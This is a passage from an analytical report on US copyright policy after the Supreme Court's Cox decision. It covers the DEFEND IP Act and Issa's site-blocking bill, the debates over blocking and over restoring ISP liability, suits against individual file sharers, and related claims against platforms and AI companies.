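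| | DEFEND IP Act | American Copyright Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lofgren (D) and Cline (R) in the House; Tillis (R), Coons (D), Blackburn (R) and Schiff (D) in the Senate | Issa (R) in the House |
| Internet providers covered | Those with at least 50,000 subscribers | Those with at least 100,000 US users or subscribers |
| DNS resolvers covered | Public resolvers with over $100 million in annual revenue | Those with at least 100,000 US users |
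| VPNs covered | No, if the company offers only VPN or similar services | Those with at least 100,000 US users |
| Compensation for a wrongly blocked site | None | Up to $250,000 |
| Last reported status | Senate version (S. 5529) in the Judiciary Committee | Introduced in the House |

Issa's bill would give companies 14 to 30 days to obey a blocking order, according to Van der Sar's *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries*. A judge could shorten that period for live events, or for films and television programs that leak within 24 hours of their release. The DEFEND IP Act would let a rights holder get an order before a live broadcast begins by showing that a site will probably carry it. These provisions matter more to sports leagues than to record labels, because a song keeps most of its value after the first day.

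Neither bill lets a judge dictate how a company blocks a site, so it is unclear how VPNs would comply with Issa's bill, which requires them to prevent access "from the United States". A VPN could block the site on its American servers, but an American customer could avoid the block by connecting through a server in Amsterdam. It could also block the site for everyone who connects from an American address, whichever server they choose.

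Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and there appear to be no reports of a vote on either by early December. Issa is retiring and Tillis did not seek reelection, so other members would have to reintroduce them. The DEFEND IP Act seems more likely to return because it has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, including Adam Schiff, whose Senate term runs until 2031.

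### Arguments for and against blocking

Supporters can point to other countries' long experience with blocking. The law professor Bhamati Viswanathan (2026), who sits on an advisory board of the Copyright Alliance, told Issa's subcommittee on June 30 that more than 50 developed countries had adopted court-ordered blocking. The US Copyright Office reviewed foreign blocking laws in 2023 and told senators that, on the public evidence, blocking helped reduce infringement "when applied appropriately".

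Viswanathan also presented blocking as a remedy for *Cox*, which she said made it hard to pursue intermediaries that exist to foster infringement. This misreads the ruling, since such a company would still be liable under one of the two remaining routes. Her stronger argument is that the operator of a pirate site abroad can ignore an American judgment, but an American provider has to obey a court order.

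The bills would also require less of providers than the labels demanded in their lawsuits. A provider would not have to disconnect anyone or decide whether a notice was accurate. Under the DEFEND IP Act, a provider that complied in good faith would be immune from liability and could ask the rights holder to pay part of the cost. That may explain why the loudest objections have come from digital rights groups.

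One of their objections is that blocks can hit the wrong sites. EFF points out that many websites share an IP address or run on the same cloud service, so a provider that blocks a pirate site's address may cut off unrelated sites. A provider can reduce this risk by blocking the site's name in its resolver, but users can get around that more easily.

EFF published criticisms of both bills on October 2. In *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, Mullin (2026) argues that blocking would undermine basic internet infrastructure. In *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*, Trendacosta (2026) denies that the DEFEND IP Act would protect intellectual property at all. Another advocacy group, Public Knowledge, warns that an order against a global DNS resolver would block a site for users everywhere. This is a real risk, but it could be avoided because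 a resolver can in principle give different answers to users in different countries.

Brandon Butler, who leads Re:Create, a coalition that includes library groups and start-ups, goes further in *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy* (2026). He writes that Lofgren's original bill "could be the end of the internet as we know it". That claim is hard to reconcile with the many countries that already block pirate sites and still have a working internet.

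The sponsors' assurances about due process also deserve some skepticism. Lofgren's office says every order would require an American court's approval and clear evidence. But few operators of foreign pirate sites are likely to appear in an American court, so judges would often hear only from the rights holder when deciding whether a site qualifies. The operator of a wrongly accused site might not find out in time to object. The operator could ask the court to change the order afterward but would get no compensation under the DEFEND IP Act.

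Blocking websites would only indirectly address the file sharing in the suits the record labels dropped. A block could stop a Verizon subscriber from visiting an index site to find a torrent file, but subscribers who already had the file could still exchange pieces of a song directly. The labels' trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America, supports the DEFEND IP Act anyway, along with the film studios' Motion Picture Association and more than a dozen other organizations.

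### The campaign to restore liability

Congress could also change the liability rules themselves. The most prominent official to raise this is Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who began criticizing *Cox* at a Stanford Law School event on April 3, nine days after the decision. She called it "shocking" that the Court had thrown out decades of law with so little analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court’s ‘Shocking’ Cox Opinion* (2026). She described these as personal views, according to law professor Rebecca Tushnet's *Commemorating 50 Years of the 1976 Copyright Act, Stanford Law School* (2026).

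The labels' lawyer later told the Fifth Circuit that the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, had called the decision "cataclysmic". *New Legislation May Be Necessary To Fix Flawed Cox Ruling*, an article by the lawyer Michael Cicero, used the milder phrase "somewhat cataclysmic" on April 27, 2026, two weeks before Perlmutter testified to the Senate.

In written testimony for that hearing, on May 12, Perlmutter (2026) listed the copyright issues she considered ready for legislation. One was an order requiring providers to block foreign pirate sites, without any finding that the providers were liable and without exposing them to damages. She did not list restoring contributory liability.

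Senator Mazie Hirono asked Perlmutter whether *Cox* had upset the balance of the DMCA. Perlmutter answered that the ruling had left "a bit of a hole in the law", according to *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026). She suggested that Congress could fill it by writing contributory infringement into the Copyright Act, or could deal with online piracy through blocking orders. She also told the senators that the ruling had "altered the incentives" for online companies to curb infringement, according to *This may be the "moment" to rewrite copyright law* (Complete Music Update, 2026).

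To restore liability, Congress would have to choose a standard. If it wrote the old test of knowledge and material contribution into the statute, providers would again face suits like the ones against Verizon and Altice. Adopting Justice Sotomayor's aiding-and-abetting test would change much less, because Cox would have won under it too. As of early December 2026, no member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to do either. Complete Music Update doubts that President Trump would support one, because the technology industry has more influence in the White House and Trump has already tried to fire Perlmutter.

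Josh Bercu of USTelecom, a trade group for broadband companies, replied to Perlmutter on June 10 in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (Bercu, 2026). He wrote that the decision "did not bless piracy" and "did not tell ISPs to ignore infringement". Both statements are correct, but neither addresses Perlmutter's point about incentives. A provider can now ignore infringement notices with much less legal risk.

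Perlmutter requested blocking orders in her official testimony. Band objects that her hostility to the ruling is her own view and not the position of the United States, which is a fair caution against treating her Stanford remarks, though not that testimony, as government policy.

IPWatchdog's *The Real-World Implications of the Supreme Court’s Cox Decision* (2026), published a week after Bercu's article on the same website, defends the creators' side. It argues that large companies can partly make up for weaker liability rules with their legal teams and business deals, while individual creators and small businesses often cannot. This argument is more persuasive about websites than about internet providers, since a lone photographer was never likely to sue Verizon over its subscribers' piracy, but the photographer Michael Grecco did sue Twitter over pictures on its site.

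### Suing the subscribers

People who share pirated files are still liable as direct infringers after *Cox*, and rights holders can seek the same statutory damages from them as from a provider. In *Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset* (2012), a case from the labels' first campaign against individuals, the Eighth Circuit approved $222,000 in damages against a Minnesota woman for 24 songs.

The first obstacle is finding out whom to sue. A rights holder that has only an IP address usually sues an unnamed "John Doe" and asks the judge for permission to subpoena the provider immediately for the subscriber's name. A federal privacy law, 47 U.S.C. 551, lets a cable company disclose the name under a court order after notifying the subscriber, who can then object.

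Courts often grant these requests, even to plaintiffs that sue in bulk. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2020), the D.C. Circuit reversed a trial judge who had denied a subpoena request from Strike 3, a company that makes pornographic films and has filed thousands of such suits. The appeals court held that the judge should not have treated the company's request less favorably because of the kind of films it made.

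A court clerk can issue the faster DMCA subpoena without a lawsuit, but it requires a valid takedown notice, and a provider that only carries traffic has nothing to take down. The D.C. Circuit rejected the use of these subpoenas against such providers in 2003, in a dispute between the labels' trade group and Verizon. The Eighth Circuit agreed in 2005, and the Ninth Circuit did in 2025.

A rights holder who learns a subscriber's name must still connect that person to the piracy. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced an infringement to the account of a man who ran an adult care home, where residents and visitors could use the connection. The Ninth Circuit held that being the account holder was not enough to make him a plausible infringer. It also rejected the claim that he was liable for failing to police the connection. *Cox* should make such failure-to-police claims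 even harder to win, because someone who merely shares a household connection has not encouraged anyone to pirate.

Cost is another obstacle to suing individuals. At $405 per case, filing separate suits against the 500 Verizon subscribers with the most notices would cost about $200,000. The labels could easily afford that, but lawyers would cost far more, and few households could pay a large judgment. The deadline for suing over the oldest claims has also passed. The last notice for the address with 4,450 notices came in August 2023, so the normal three-year limit for suing over it ran out in August 2026.

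The major labels do not appear to have resumed mass suits against individuals since *Cox*. They might still sue a few heavy file sharers as a deterrent. But their earlier campaign targeted thousands of people without ending piracy, and they would now have to explain why they were suing music fans again.

Small rights holders can also use the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal in the Copyright Office. Perlmutter told the Senate that the board had received more than 2,000 claims and that most parties represented themselves. The board can award at most $30,000 per case. Anyone who receives a claim can refuse to take part, and about 30 percent do. A claimant also has to know whom to name, so the board is of little use against anonymous file sharers.

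### Whether providers have changed what they do

Critics of *Cox* expect providers to do less about piracy. Sotomayor warned that the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete, and Corwin (2026) calls the result a "nullification of the DMCA safe harbor". So far, no large provider appears to have announced that it has stopped forwarding notices or disconnecting repeat infringers, and there seems to be no public data comparing disconnections before and after March 2026.

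Grande resumed disconnecting subscribers only after the labels sued, which suggests that the threat of liability matters. But it had also disconnected subscribers years before anyone sued a provider on this theory, so fear of lawsuits has not been its only reason to act.

Providers still have reasons to keep their piracy policies. The safe harbor can still protect them from damages on vicarious claims, and forwarding notices automatically should cost little once a company has the software. A provider that openly abandoned its policy might also give a plaintiff evidence that it wanted customers who pirate. Providers are therefore most likely to make quiet changes, such as disconnecting fewer customers while keeping the same written policy. Some may have had little to change, since Verizon had allegedly ignored many notices even before the ruling.

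If a provider quietly changed how it disconnects customers, the change would be difficult to detect. Cox's and Grande's disconnection figures became public because the plaintiffs obtained company records and used them in court. With most of the lawsuits over, outsiders are less likely to see such records. Rights holders could still count how often the same IP addresses turn up in their monitoring, but a rise could reflect more people pirating rather than fewer disconnections.

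### Claims against other companies

The *Cox* test is not limited to internet providers, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) expects it to protect AI companies and online shops. Plaintiffs in other cases have had to prove that the defendant induced infringement, show that its service was tailored to infringement, or rely on different claims.

The music publishers suing Anthropic dropped their contributory infringement claims the day before Anthropic was due to ask for summary judgment, according to Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026). Anthropic still argued in its filing that *Cox* was "fatal" to those claims because the company had not encouraged users to generate infringing text and its Claude model has substantial lawful uses.

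News publishers suing Microsoft sought to allege that the company had "tailored" systems to infringement. That is difficult to argue because a general AI system, like an internet connection, has many lawful uses. Their claim would be stronger if they identified a specific component with no lawful use, as the authors suing NVIDIA did with its download scripts.

The music publishers' dispute with X, formerly Twitter, is harder to interpret. In 2023, 17 publishers sued for more than $250 million over nearly 1,700 works that users had posted. In 2024, a judge dismissed their claims of direct and vicarious infringement, leaving only part of their claim of contributory infringement, a form of liability that *Cox* later narrowed. X cited *Cox* in its defense.

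On July 16, 2026, X and the publishers asked to end the case with prejudice, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X, Major Labels End Dispute Over Music on Social-Media Platform* (2026). *Cox* had weakened the publishers' position, but X also gave up an antitrust suit it had filed in January, accusing them of conspiring to force up license prices. The publishers may have traded a weakened claim for an end to that suit. Neither side has said whether they also agreed on payment or a license.
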